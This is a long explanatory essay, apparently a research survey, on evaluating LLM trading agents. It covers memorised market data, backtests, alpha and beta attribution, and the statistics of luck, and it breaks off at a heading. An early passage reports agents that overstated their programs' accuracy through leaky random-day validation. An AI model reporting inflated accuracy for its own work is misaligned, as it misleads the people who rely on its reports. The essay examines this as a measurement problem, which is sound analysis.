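Data snooping means trying many strategies on the same data and reporting the best. If a researcher tests 20 unrelated strategies over one year, each with an expected return of zero and an annual volatility of 16%, the best will on average return about 30%, or 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Statistical corrections exist, but applying them requires knowing how many strategies the researcher tried.

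An agent can also overestimate the accuracy of a program it writes. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) had four Claude models write programs to forecast how instruments would rank by their returns over a 20-day period, using futures data with the dates and names removed. To estimate a program's accuracy, an agent trains it on part of the data and validates it on the rest. If the agent picks the validation days at random, the estimate can be too high because the training data reveals much of the returns the program is tested on. For example, the 20-day return that starts on a Tuesday shares 19 of its days with the one that starts on Wednesday.

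The researchers scored each program by the correlation between its ranking and the true one, and typical scores were a little above 0.1. In 26 of the 28 runs that validated on random days, the claimed score was more than 0.2 too high. In the 115 runs that kept the data in time order, claimed scores were about right, with a median 0.009 below the actual score. When the prompt also required a gap (an "embargo") between the training and validation periods, no claimed score was more than 0.049 too high.

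Here, the leak is evidence about the model. On seven of the ten prompts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 validated on randomly chosen days in 18 of 35 runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 never did. Several agents noticed the problem and chose a safer split.

However, a validation period isn't necessarily representative just because it comes after the training data. In the validation period, 96% of the programs had negative scores, but over the next four years, 98% had positive scores in every year.

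### FINSABER: two decades instead of a few months

Early papers on LLM trading agents reported large gains from small tests. FinMem traded five stocks for six months, and TradingAgents traded three stocks for three months. Li, Kim and colleagues built a backtesting system called FINSABER to see whether such results would last. They first reran FinMem on four stocks from October 2022 to April 2023, a period in which it had done well.

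| Stock | FinMem, as first reported | FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +61.8% | +5.3% | −20.5% |
| Netflix | +36.4% | +16.2% | +43.1% |
| Amazon | +4.9% | −20.1% | −13.3% |
| Microsoft | +23.3% | +12.8% | +21.2% |
| Average | +31.6% | +3.6% | +7.6% |

With the smaller model GPT-4o-mini, the average was 12.0%. The reruns aren't exact copies, because the earlier papers left out details such as trading costs. Still, an agent whose average return drops from 32% to 4% or 12% in a rerun hasn't shown much skill. The whole test period was also before GPT-4o's training cutoff.

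The main test covers 2004 to 2024. For each period tested, FINSABER takes the companies that were in the S&P 500 when the period began, including those that later disappeared from the market, and chooses a few by a fixed method, such as picking five at random. Each trading strategy then runs separately on each stock. On the randomly picked stocks, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32 and returned 6.7% a year. FinMem had a ratio of −0.25 and an annual return slightly below zero. FinAgent, the other LLM agent tested, had a ratio of 0.09 and returned 4.5% a year.

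In FINSABER's test on stocks chosen because they had recently risen, FinAgent returned 14.0% a year, compared with 9.9% for buy-and-hold. But its average Sharpe ratio was 0.10, compared with 0.38 for buy-and-hold, even though its volatility was lower. A few very good stocks or years probably produced most of the gain. Li and colleagues found no statistically significant alpha for either agent.

FINSABER does not correct for the model's memory of past markets. Its designers argue that memory could only have helped the LLMs, so their failure still counts against them. This is reasonable but not certain, because knowledge of a company can also make a model's judgments worse. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, call this the distraction effect. They found that GPT-3.5 judged headlines better with the company's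 name removed, even for the period covered by its training. The FINSABER results also concern two agents from the GPT-4o era, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, though they are good evidence that the early claims were inflated.

### StockBench: a short period after the cutoff

*StockBench* uses a short test period to avoid data the models may have seen in training. It reports that GPT-5 could correctly describe Apple's 2021 share price without searching the web, so the test covers 82 trading days from March to June 2025, after the training cutoffs of the main models at the time. Thirteen models each started with $100,000 and traded 20 heavily weighted stocks from the Dow Jones index once a day. The published results average three runs per model.

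Eight of the 13 models beat buying and holding, which returned 0.4%, although according to the abstract most models struggle to do so. The eight led by at most about two percentage points, and the simulation did not include trading costs.

Even with clean data, the models' results and ranking also depended heavily on the set-up. Kimi K2 lost 4.6% when it had five stocks to choose from, gained 3.2% with ten and lost 0.5% with 30. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B came last in a falling market from January to April 2025 and first in a rising one from May to August.

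Market data that is new to one model may be in a later model's training data. GPT-5.6 Luna's cutoff is February 2026 and Claude Haiku 5.5's is June 2026, so both may have read about the spring of 2025. StockBench plans to keep moving its test period forward, but then newer and older models will have traded under different market conditions.

### Other defences against memory

Hiding names is a popular alternative to using fresh data, but a model can often still recognise the company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from the statements that chief executives make at the start of earnings calls. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It also recognised the furniture company Ethan Allen, and the quarter, from a passage about production delays and order backlogs. A failure to identify the company wouldn't show that the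 text was anonymous, because a model may still recognise the industry or the period, especially if the text describes an event as hard to disguise as the crash of spring 2020.

Masking also removes information that an honest trader would use. *Anonymization and Information Loss* points out that the same announcement can signal deepening trouble at a retailer near bankruptcy and disciplined cost management at a profitable technology company. An agent that does worse without names may have been relying on its memory of the outcome, or just on useful knowledge about the business.

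Another defence is to tell the model not to use information from after the date of the simulated trade. The trading prompt in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) includes the instruction "Base your decision ONLY on the data provided". Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested a similar instruction by telling GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and forecast whether American economic growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for periods before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for later periods up to its actual training cutoff, but only 40% of the time for periods after that cutoff.

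A worse score wouldn't have shown that the instruction worked, either. The output would look the same whether the model was forecasting honestly or imitating a forecaster who didn't know the answer. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that no set of such instructions can recover what the model would have forecast without the later knowledge. The same problem arises when someone trains a model to forget information and then checks only its answers.

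The most thorough defence is a point-in-time model, trained only on text from before a chosen date. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents a series of these with yearly cutoffs. Its model's readings of news headlines predicted next-day returns about as well as those of Llama 3.2 3B, an ordinary small model. Each standard deviation of the signal corresponded to 28.3 basis points of return for DatedGPT and 29.5 for Llama. This suggests that memory added little to that task. But DatedGPT has only 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so its results can't be carried over to a frontier model. Testing Claude or GPT this way would require their makers to train a separate version for every starting date.

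*FORESIGHT-9* (2026) has agents trade in nine invented futures instead of past markets. The agents' rankings on market history from 2020 to 2026 had a median correlation of −0.80 with their rankings in those futures, so agents that ranked high on the past tended to rank low in the simulations. However, the futures are stress scenarios, and real markets may turn out more like the past than like any of them.

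### Length against cleanliness

Researchers often run a long backtest and then check the result on a few months of data from after the model's training cutoff. Lopez-Lira and colleagues object that those few months are usually too small a sample to distinguish skill from memory. They say post-cutoff data should be the main test if there is enough of it to be informative.

Wang's earnings study shows how little clean data there can be. Only 75 of its 598 announcements came after every model's cutoff. To be significantly better than a coin, a model had to call more than 62.7% of those 75 correctly, compared with 54.2% of the full set. For larger samples, the bar is roughly:

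accuracy needed = 50% + 98% ÷ √(number of announcements)

A model with a true accuracy of 53% would need to predict about 1,070 announcements to have an even chance of reaching statistical significance. Fifty-six companies make 224 announcements a year, so a test on new announcements would take nearly five years, and the model would be out of use by then. A backtest can use 1,070 past announcements immediately, but the model's training data may include their outcomes.

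## Separating a trader's return from the market's

Even on data that no model has seen, an agent's profit may have nothing to do with its choices. An S&P 500 fund bought on 2 January 2026 had gained 12.1% by 11 November. None of the six models that Wang tested averaged more than 8.1% over the same months. In 2022, when the fund lost money, all six models beat it on average because they kept more than half their money in cash. Whether the same LLMs looked like good traders would therefore have depended on the year of the contest.

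Investment firms guard against this mistake with performance attribution, which splits a return into the part due to the market, the part due to well-known investing styles, and a remainder that may reflect the trader's own choices.

### Alpha and beta

The simplest split uses a single regression. Jensen (1968), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, used it to judge 115 American funds:

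Rp − Rf = α + β × (Rm − Rf) + ε

Rp is the trader's return over one period, such as a day, Rf is the return on cash, and Rm is the return on the market. Each day gives one point on a chart, with the market's return above cash on the horizontal axis and the trader's on the vertical. The regression finds the straight line that best fits the points. Its slope is beta (β), which is how much the portfolio tends to move when the market moves by 1%. Alpha (α) is where the line crosses the vertical axis, which is the trader's average return above cash on days when the market earns the same as cash. The error term ε is each day's distance above or below the line.

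Suppose that over a year cash earns 1%, the market earns 10%, and an agent with a beta of 1.5 earns 18%. The agent beat the market by 8 percentage points. But an investor could have had the same beta by borrowing an amount equal to half their capital and investing the total in an index fund.

return from exposure = 1% + 1.5 × (10% − 1%) = 14.5%

alpha = 18% − 14.5% = 3.5%

Jensen interpreted alpha as the return due to a manager's ability to forecast prices. The funds in the study had an average beta of 0.84 and an average alpha of −1.1% a year after expenses. Alpha was positive for 39 of the 115 funds but statistically significant for only three, about as many as luck alone would produce.

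### Size, value and momentum

With only one factor, any habit that beats the market at the same beta counts as skill, even if it takes no forecasting. The economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French added two such habits to the regression in 1993, and Mark Carhart added another in 1997:

Rp − Rf = α + β × (Rm − Rf) + s × SMB + h × HML + m × MOM + ε

SMB ("small minus big") is the return of small companies' shares minus that of large companies' shares. HML ("high minus low") is the return of shares that are cheap relative to the company's book value minus that of expensive ones. MOM ("momentum") is the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers. The coefficients s, h and m measure how much the portfolio's return moves with each of these factors. *Optimal Radial Weighting for Robust Mutual Fund Selection* (2026) still uses this four-factor model as the standard for choosing among 726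 American funds.

Suppose the agent in the example favoured expensive growth companies (h = −0.5) in a year when HML returned −3%, and recent winners (m = 0.3) in a year when MOM returned 5%. Each tilt added 1.5 percentage points to its return, so if its beta is still 1.5 and it had no size tilt, its alpha falls from 3.5% to 0.5%.

Subtracting these styles makes sense because a simple rule can follow them, so paying for an LLM to do the same thing would waste money. Wang's comparison strategies included a trend-following rule based on moving averages of past prices, with no forecast and no language model. It made 67.4% in 2020 and 19.0% in 2026, more than any of the agents.

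However, the subtraction can also remove returns that came from skill. If an agent reads the news, correctly predicts that growth companies are about to do well, and buys them, the regression attributes the profit to growth exposure rather than to the forecast.

### The choice of benchmark portfolio

Alpha depends on the benchmark portfolio. Suppose the agent that earned 18% bought only technology shares. Technology shares as a whole returned 16% that year, and the agent's portfolio moved 1.2% for every 1% move in them. With a risk-free rate of 1%, exposure to technology explains a return of 1% + 1.2 × (16% − 1%) = 19%, so the agent's alpha is −1%.

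Both calculations are correct. Comparing the agent's return with the whole market's gives the agent credit for choosing technology shares, while comparing that return with the technology sector's gives it credit only for choosing among them. If the contest's organisers offered little besides technology shares, as Nof1 did in season 1.5 of Alpha Arena, the technology benchmark is fairer because the agent didn't choose the sector.

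The same thing happens with real results. In Wang's 2020 test with company names hidden, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 25.4%, which was 8 percentage points more than the S&P 500 fund but 15 points less than an equal holding of the 56 companies it could choose from. Marginal Revolution's *Do AI-powered mutual funds outperform the market?* (2021) quotes a study by Rui Chen and Jinjuan Ren in which AI-powered funds beat funds run by humans but did not beat the market.

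The choice of benchmark also affects how funds rank. Lehmann and Modest (1985), in *Mutual Fund Performance Evaluation*, ranked mutual funds against several respectable benchmarks and found little similarity between the rankings. How the benchmark was constructed mattered a great deal, and the exact number of factors much less.

Anyone who picks the benchmark after seeing the results can often find one that makes the trader look good. Naming the benchmark before trading starts prevents this.

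### Allocation and selection

Regression needs only a series of returns. With the trader's holdings as well, Brinson attribution, named after the investment manager Gary Brinson, can show which decisions paid. Suppose the agent's 18% came from an account without leverage, and the market consists of two sectors of equal size:

| Sector | Weight in market | Weight in agent's portfolio | Sector's return | Agent's return in sector |
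|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 50% | 80% | 20% | 21% |
| Energy | 50% | 20% | 0% | 6% |

The market returned 10%, so there are 8 points to explain. Each of the following sums runs over both sectors:

allocation = sum of (agent's weight − market weight) × (sector's return − market's return) = 0.3 × 10 + (−0.3) × (−10) = 6 points

selection = sum of market weight × (agent's return in sector − sector's return) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.5 points

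interaction = sum of (agent's weight − market weight) × (agent's return in sector − sector's return) = 0.3 × 1 + (−0.3) × 6 = −1.5 points

Most of the gain came from favouring technology. The agent also picked shares well, especially in energy, but the interaction term is negative because the agent put little money where its picks were best. Brinson attribution doesn't adjust for risk, so if technology shares have a high beta, part of the 6 points for allocation comes from ordinary market exposure.

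Wang made a similar comparison by replacing each of the agents' holdings with a random stock and keeping the weights. When the replacements could come from any sector, the agents' real returns ranked at the 55th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill. When each replacement came from the same sector as the original stock, they ranked at the 48th. The agents may have gained slightly from their choice of sectors, but nothing from their choice of stocks within them.

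### Tests of market timing

A trader can also add value by holding more shares before the market rises and fewer before it falls. On the chart of daily returns, successful timing bends the line upwards at both ends. In 1966 Jack Treynor and Kay Mazuy proposed testing for this by adding a squared term:

Rp − Rf = α + β × (Rm − Rf) + γ × (Rm − Rf)² + ε

A positive gamma (γ) is evidence of timing. Roy Henriksson and Robert Merton used two straight lines instead of a curve:

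Rp − Rf = α + β × (Rm − Rf) + γ × max(0, Rf − Rm) + ε

The last term is zero when the market beats cash, so a portfolio with a β of 1.2 and a γ of 0.8 has a beta of 1.2 when the market beats cash and 0.4 when it trails cash. A positive γ doesn't prove that the trader can forecast, because a trader who always holds put options, which pay out when the market falls, will also have one. In that case the cost of the options lowers alpha.

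Wang's agents timed the 2020 crash badly. On average, they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak on 19 February and 14% at its low on 23 March. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they had raised this to only 42%.

A single good day can give a misleading impression of a trader's overall performance. In LiveTradeBench, a 50-day test by Yu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved money into cash before a sharp fall on 10 October 2025 and lost the least of all 21 models that day. Over the whole test, however, it had the second-lowest return in the stock market.

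### When beta changes

The basic regression assumes that beta is roughly constant. Suppose an agent holds only an index fund or cash. For six months it holds the fund at twice its capital, and the market gains 12% more than cash. It then moves entirely into cash for six months, and the market returns 6% less than cash. Ignoring compounding, the agent earned 24 percentage points more than cash and the market earned 6 more. The regression gives a beta of about 1, so the agent's alpha is 18 points even though it never picked a stock. If it had held cash in the first half and doubled its exposure in the second, its alpha would have been −18 points. In both cases, the alpha depends on a single decision about when to hold the fund, which may have been luck.

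Jensen knew about this problem and showed that a manager who can time the market will have an estimated beta that is too low and an alpha that is too high. He considered this tolerable because the method would only exaggerate a real ability. Lehmann and Modest are less comfortable with it, citing a proof that when managers time the market, someone who sees only the returns may be unable to tell superior managers from inferior ones.

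Market timing may distort alpha only slightly for ordinary funds. *Jensen's alpha and the market‐timing puzzle* compares alpha with measures that allow for timing and finds them virtually identical for American mutual funds. But mutual funds change their exposure slowly, and some AI traders have changed theirs much faster. In Alpha Arena, a single order by Claude added bitcoin exposure worth six and a half times its account. Even without borrowing, the models in LiveTradeBench cut their average cash holding from 17% to 7.5% within four trading days in August 2025.

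Daily records of holdings largely solve this problem, because the analyst can calculate each day's exposure directly instead of estimating an average.

### Small gains and hidden losses

Some strategies earn a little almost every month and occasionally lose a lot. Suppose that each month an agent stakes half its capital on a prediction-market contract priced at 98 cents, for an event whose true probability is 97%. If the event happens, the agent gains about 1% of its capital. If it doesn't, the agent loses half its capital. On average, the agent loses 1 cent per contract.

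The chance of winning 12 times in a row is 0.97 to the power of 12, or 69%. So in most years the record shows 12 steady gains that compound to 13%. Its volatility and beta are close to zero, its alpha is about 1% a month before subtracting interest on cash, and its Sharpe ratio is enormous. The usual measure of uncertainty doesn't help, because it is calculated from the variation in the record, and there is hardly any.

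Selling options or insurance can produce the same pattern. A regression on the returns can't detect a loss that hasn't happened yet, but a list of the agent's positions would show that half the account depended on one event. Short contests reward such strategies because the contest usually ends before the loss occurs.

### Alpha estimates for AI traders

Wang's study has the most thorough factor regressions of LLM agents, controlling for the market, company size, growth and momentum. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The standard error of a single run's alpha was typically 7.2 percentage points a year, so an agent would have needed an alpha of about 14% to reach significance. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged an alpha of −8.4% in 2020 and 3.5% in 2026. The 2026 figure is the same as the alpha of the agent in the worked example.

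The average over all runs, −2.3% a year (95% confidence interval −4.7% to 0.1%), is more informative. It is good evidence that mid-sized models don't have a large edge when they choose among giant companies once a week using public headlines. It is weak evidence about stronger models, smaller companies or agents with better data.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, used daily holdings instead. Their test gave ten models simulated money to trade large Chinese companies' shares from January 2024 to April 2026, with names and dates hidden. For each day, they estimated how much the market paid for traits such as momentum and volatility, then multiplied those payments by each portfolio's exposure to the traits. Whatever remained was stock selection. Five of the ten results, in percent:

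| Model | Return on leaderboard | Market | Style | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3 | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3 | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8 | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4 | +38.5 | +23.1 | −43.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2 | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 |

The index of these companies rose 36.9%, and five of the ten models beat it. But only Claude Opus 4.7 had a selection result above zero, and GPT-5.5 ranked second by return but sixth by selection. Zhu and colleagues give no standard errors for these figures, so the difference between +0.2 and −0.7 may be due to chance.

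The components also don't add up to the leaderboard returns. Compounding could explain most of the gap for Qwen, but not for GPT-5.5, whose components sum to only 36.9%. The leaderboard uses each model's median run and the attribution uses the average, so one or two poor runs may explain GPT-5.5's gap.

The test may also understate an agent's skill. The agents saw only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them, and the nine styles that Zhu and colleagues subtract are based on the same kind of data. Much of the profit from using this information well would therefore be classified as style. This explains the large negative numbers less well, because DeepSeek and Kimi earned plenty from the market and style but lost most or all of it through their choice of stocks.

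The best evidence for an edge comes from *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026). Every night from April 2025 to January 2026, Chen and Pu had a leading American model search the web and score about 1,000 large American companies. They calculated the return from holding the 20 highest-scoring stocks from one morning's opening to the next. This portfolio gained about 50%, compared with 26% for the index. After adjustment for six factors, its alpha was 0.184% a day, or about 46% a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 83%. The model could not have memorized these returns, because it scored the stocks before the returns occurred.

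However, the tables in the same paper give a smaller alpha, 0.334% a day. This fits the reported gain better, because the average daily return in the tables would have compounded to about 75% over the 158 days in the regression.

The beta of about 0.3 is also surprisingly low for 20 large growth companies. Chen and Pu measure the portfolio's returns from opening to opening, but the standard published factor returns run from close to close. If they used those factors without adjustment, the mismatch would make the estimated beta too low and, in a rising market, the estimated alpha too high. If the true beta were 1, roughly half of the alpha would disappear.

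The alpha also came mostly from the highest-scoring stocks, and the lowest-scoring ones did not reliably do worse than the market. The result can't be attributed to any one model, because Chen and Pu don't name the model and switched to the latest version whenever one came out. It is still worth replicating, preferably with a published list of each morning's picks.

The longest record for funds that manage real money is in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026). The paper classifies a hedge fund as AI-driven if its strategy description mentions AI techniques for predicting prices or generating trading signals. According to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), these funds earned about 0.5 percentage points a month more than other hedge funds before 2017, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable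 from zero after that.

The researchers also compared AI funds with other funds run by the same adviser, which removes much of the firm's effect. The AI funds did better by about 0.35 percentage points a month. Most of this record predates LLM traders, so it is evidence about professionals using machine learning.

### What account balances leave out

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* says that most research on LLM agents judges them by their profit on a leaderboard over hours or days. A final balance is a single number, so it cannot be used to work out both alpha and beta.

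*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites DeepFund, a live test in which only one of nine models made money over 24 trading days while the S&P 500 fell 6.9%. Suppose one of the others lost 5%. A leaderboard based on returns would rank it the same whatever its beta. But if its beta was 1, it did 1.9 points better than its market exposure would predict. If it kept most of its money in cash and had a beta of 0.2, market exposure accounts for a loss of only 1.4%, and the other 3.6 points came from its own choices.

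Reporting risk alongside returns doesn't separate a trader's return from the market's. LiveTradeBench's results table gives each model's return, Sharpe ratio, volatility, win rate and largest fall from a peak, but no alpha, beta or return from holding the same shares. All 21 models gained between 1.8% and 6.3% in stocks, with similar volatilities. On Polymarket, where there was no rising market to lift all their returns, the same models' returns ranged from −58% to +21%. This suggests that most of the stock profits came from the market, but the table doesn't provide enough information to check.

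Anyone could estimate a trader's alpha and beta from daily account values. Daily holdings would also show changes in leverage and bets that risk a rare large loss. The software that runs a contest already has to track values and holdings to keep the accounts.

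## How much of a trading record is luck

Any estimate of a trader's alpha or Sharpe ratio contains luck, and over a few weeks it contains little else.

### How long a record has to be

Suppose a trader earns an average of m percent a year above cash, with a volatility of σ, and one year's result has no bearing on the next. Good and bad years partly cancel out, so after T years the trader's average return typically misses its true value by σ ÷ √T. The t-statistic divides the measured average by this typical error:

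t = m ÷ (σ ÷ √T) = (m ÷ σ) × √T = Sharpe ratio × √years

A trader with no skill gets a t-statistic above 2 or below −2 about 5% of the time, and researchers conventionally call results statistically significant from roughly those values outward. A trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about 4 years to reach a t-statistic of 2, one with a ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years, and one with a ratio of 0.25 needs about 64 years.

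Even these figures are optimistic, because half of all traders with a true ratio of 1 will still have a t below 2 after four years. A trader with that ratio needs about eight years to have an 80% chance of reaching 2.

The first season of Alpha Arena lasted 17 days, or 0.047 years. An excellent trader, with a true Sharpe ratio of 2, would finish it with an average t-statistic of 2 × √0.047, or about 0.4.

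| Length of record | Sharpe ratio needed for t = 2 |
|---|---|
| 17 days (Alpha Arena, season 1) | 9.3 |
| 82 trading days (StockBench) | 3.5 |
| 1 year | 2 |
| 4 years | 1 |
| 16 years | 0.5 |

The same arithmetic gives the uncertainty of a measured Sharpe ratio. After one year, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 on each side of the measured ratio, so it is about 3.9 wide. Wang resampled the returns from 26 runs of LLM agents, each covering about a year, and also found a median width of 3.9. An agent with a measured ratio of 1.5 could therefore have a true ratio of −0.4 or 3.4.

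The formula assumes that returns are independent. *Connecting Sharpe ratio and Student t-statistic, and beyond* (2018) derives the exact distribution of the Sharpe ratio for independent, normally distributed returns, and warns that the square-root rule becomes questionable when each return is correlated with the one before. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, shows that multiplying a monthly ratio by √12 does not generally give the annual one. If each day's return has a correlation of 0.2 with the previous day's, good and bad days tend to cluster. True annual volatility is then about 22% higher than the square-root rule gives, and the trader who needed four years would need six.

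### Many trades, few bets

A trader who makes many bets can show a small edge sooner than one who makes few. Suppose someone bets $1 at even odds on each of N unrelated events and is right with probability p. The average gain per bet is 2p − 1 dollars, and for a small edge the standard deviation is close to $1. Over N bets, the average total gain is N × (2p − 1) and the standard deviation is about √N, so their ratio is about (2p − 1) × √N.

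This is a simple case of a rule that the investment researcher Richard Grinold proposed in 1989, often called the fundamental law of active management:

information ratio ≈ information coefficient × √breadth

The information ratio is alpha divided by the volatility of the part of the return that the market does not explain. It is in effect a Sharpe ratio for alpha. The information coefficient is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which in the betting example is 2p − 1. Breadth is the number of independent bets per year.

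A trader who is right 52% of the time has an information coefficient of 0.04. With 625 independent bets a year, the information ratio is 0.04 × √625 = 1, and four years should be enough to show the skill. With 25 bets a year, the ratio is 0.04 × √25 = 0.2, and showing the same skill takes 100 years.

On this view a short contest could be informative if the entrants traded often enough. But trades are rarely independent. If N equal positions all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they are worth only this many independent ones:

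effective number of bets = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Six long positions in cryptocurrencies with a correlation of 0.7 amount to 1.3 independent bets. Diversifying into shares helps less than one might expect. *M6 Investment Challenge* (Staněk, 2024) analyses a year-long contest in which teams traded 50 American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds. Its estimates of the assets' variance and covariance imply an average correlation of about 0.34, so buying all 100 amounted to roughly three independent bets.

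Traders can remove much of this overlap by betting on how each stock will do relative to the market and its sector, but some remains. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) tested AI models that read company news and return probabilities instead of text. On 13,748 company-days between January and July 2026, their fine-tuned model's forecasts had an average daily correlation of 0.020 with the stocks' moves, after removing market and sector movements. If the forecasts had all been independent, the expected t would be 0.020 × √13,748 = 2.3. The reported t was 1.7, which corresponds to about 7,200 independent forecasts, roughly half the number made.

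Running more copies of a model adds little breadth either. Bencsik and colleagues cite a finding that ten agents built on the same language model have the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters, because they make the same mistakes.

### The best of many entrants

People pay most attention to the winner of a contest, whose record luck has inflated most. If none of the entrants has any skill, each one's t-statistic is a random draw from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest t-statistic among eight independent entrants averages 1.42, and the highest among 32 averages 2.07. The chance that at least one entrant scores above 2 is 17% with eight entrants and 52% with 32.

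Season 1.5 of Alpha Arena ran for two weeks with eight models and 32 accounts. If every entrant were guessing, the expected best t-statistic would be 1.42 among eight independent results and 2.07 among 32. Over two weeks, these correspond to annual Sharpe ratios of 7.3 and 10.6. The real accounts all traded the same assets, so their results overlapped, and the best of the 32 would be expected to score somewhat lower by luck alone. Even so, we should expect the winner of such a contest to have a very high Sharpe ratio without any skill.

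Midway through season 1, when Qwen and DeepSeek had both about doubled their money, Ross wrote a simulator that traded the same six coins at random, with leverage and trading frequency similar to the models'. About 10% of the simulated traders did as well as the leading model. By the end of the season the markets had turned, and Ross concluded that none of the models had done better than random trading.

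The 10% figure makes the mid-contest lead look more impressive than it was, because it compares the best of six models with a single random trader. Among six independent random traders, the chance that at least one would do as well as the leader is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The chance that at least two would is about 11%, and higher if they tend to hold the same coins. The simulation's results also depend on the leverage Ross chose, since random traders who borrow more double their money more often.

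Bitcoin Magazine's *Alpha Arena Reveals AI Trading Flaws*, published during the contest, raises the same objection and calls for longer runs and independent replication. It cites the writer Nassim Taleb's argument that with enough traders on Wall Street, one could easily be lucky for 20 years in a row. If being lucky means beating the market every year at even odds, that would take about a million traders. The argument is much stronger for a one-week record, because far fewer traders are needed for one to be lucky that long.

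With more entrants, even a year is too short to separate skill from luck. In the contest that Staněk analysed, 163 teams competed for the full year. The top 1% had annual Sharpe ratios of roughly 1.7 or more, but in simulations where every team picked its portfolio at random, the top 1% had ratios of about 2 or more. A statistical test showed no evidence that the teams differed in skill (p = 0.926).

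A good team would have been hard to detect in that contest, so the result does not prove that the teams were equally good. Staněk simulated a team whose expected risk-adjusted return was almost double the market's. It finished in the top ten 14.6% of the time, compared with 6.1% for a team that chose at random, and came first only 1.5% of the time.

A team that wants to finish first also has reason to choose a strategy with a poor expected return. Most teams mainly bought, so a team that mainly sold short would finish near either the top or the bottom. Staněk worked out that the best strategy for coming first was to start with mostly short positions, copy the other teams when ahead, and bet against them when far behind. In the simulations, this strategy had a negative expected return but won 1.9% of the time, more often than the skilled team. Holding all 100 assets equally had a much better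 expected return but won 0.1% of the time. In the real contest, teams that held fewer long positions than the median took 24 of the 25 top-five places across the four quarters and the full year.

### The probabilistic and deflated Sharpe ratios

Investors have the same problem when they choose the best of many strategies, and the mathematicians David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado developed two corrections for it. The first, which Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, call the probabilistic Sharpe ratio, turns a measured ratio into a degree of confidence that the true one is above some threshold. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), which applies it to strategies that LLMs discovered, gives the formula as:

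PSR = Φ[(SR − SR*) × √(n − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) ÷ 4 × SR²)]

SR is the measured ratio per day, n is the number of days, and SR* is the threshold, usually zero. Φ is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below the number in brackets. Skewness is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and kurtosis is high when days with extreme gains or losses are common.

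Suppose an agent has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 over 252 trading days, or 0.126 per day. If its returns follow a bell curve (skewness 0, kurtosis 3), the probabilistic Sharpe ratio (PSR), which estimates the probability that the true Sharpe ratio is above zero, is 97.7%. With a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 20, the PSR falls to 95.1%. Adjusting for skewness and kurtosis therefore lowers the PSR of strategies that risk a rare large loss, but only after such a loss has occurred.

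The second correction raises the threshold. The deflated Sharpe ratio, from Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, replaces zero with the best ratio one would expect from N attempts without skill:

SR* = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1 ÷ N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1 ÷ (N × e))]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the attempts, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If the agent was the best of eight, and the ratios varied only as much as luck would make them (√V = 0.063 per day), the bracket comes to 1.46 and the threshold to 0.092 per day. The agent's 97.7% drops to 70%, even though its trades are the same. If it was the best of 32, the threshold is 0.132, higher than the agent's own ratio, and the figure drops to 46%.

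*From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) searched 901 policies for trading Pepsi's shares against Coca-Cola's, and the best had a deflated figure of only 42%. In *Portfolio Optimisation with Causal Networks* (2026), accounting for 146 trials lowered one method's figure only from 96.4% to 92.5%, which is still below the usual bar of 95%. The drop was small probably because the trials gave similar Sharpe ratios, which keeps V small.

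For an AI trader, the count of attempts should include every prompt, model and harness version that someone tried and dropped. Dehkordi and colleagues kept a permanent log of every variant they evaluated and sealed the 2026 results until they had fixed their analysis plan. Their fine-tuned model had an information coefficient of 0.065 in the last quarter they used for choosing models and 0.020 in the sealed test. Some trading conditions they picked on the earlier data had Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8, but these also failed in the sealed test.

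A deflated Sharpe ratio of 95% does not mean that the trader has a 95% chance of being skilled. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists misreading p-values among five common errors in work on Sharpe ratios. Suppose one AI trader in a hundred has a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and the rest have no skill. After a year, 26% of the skilled traders and 5% of the unskilled ones will pass a 95% test. Because there are far more unskilled traders, only about 5% of those who pass are skilled. If one trader in ten were skilled, the figure would be 37%. The paper recommends methods that account for the share of traders who are skilled, but nobody knows that share for AI traders.

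### Luck among human fund managers

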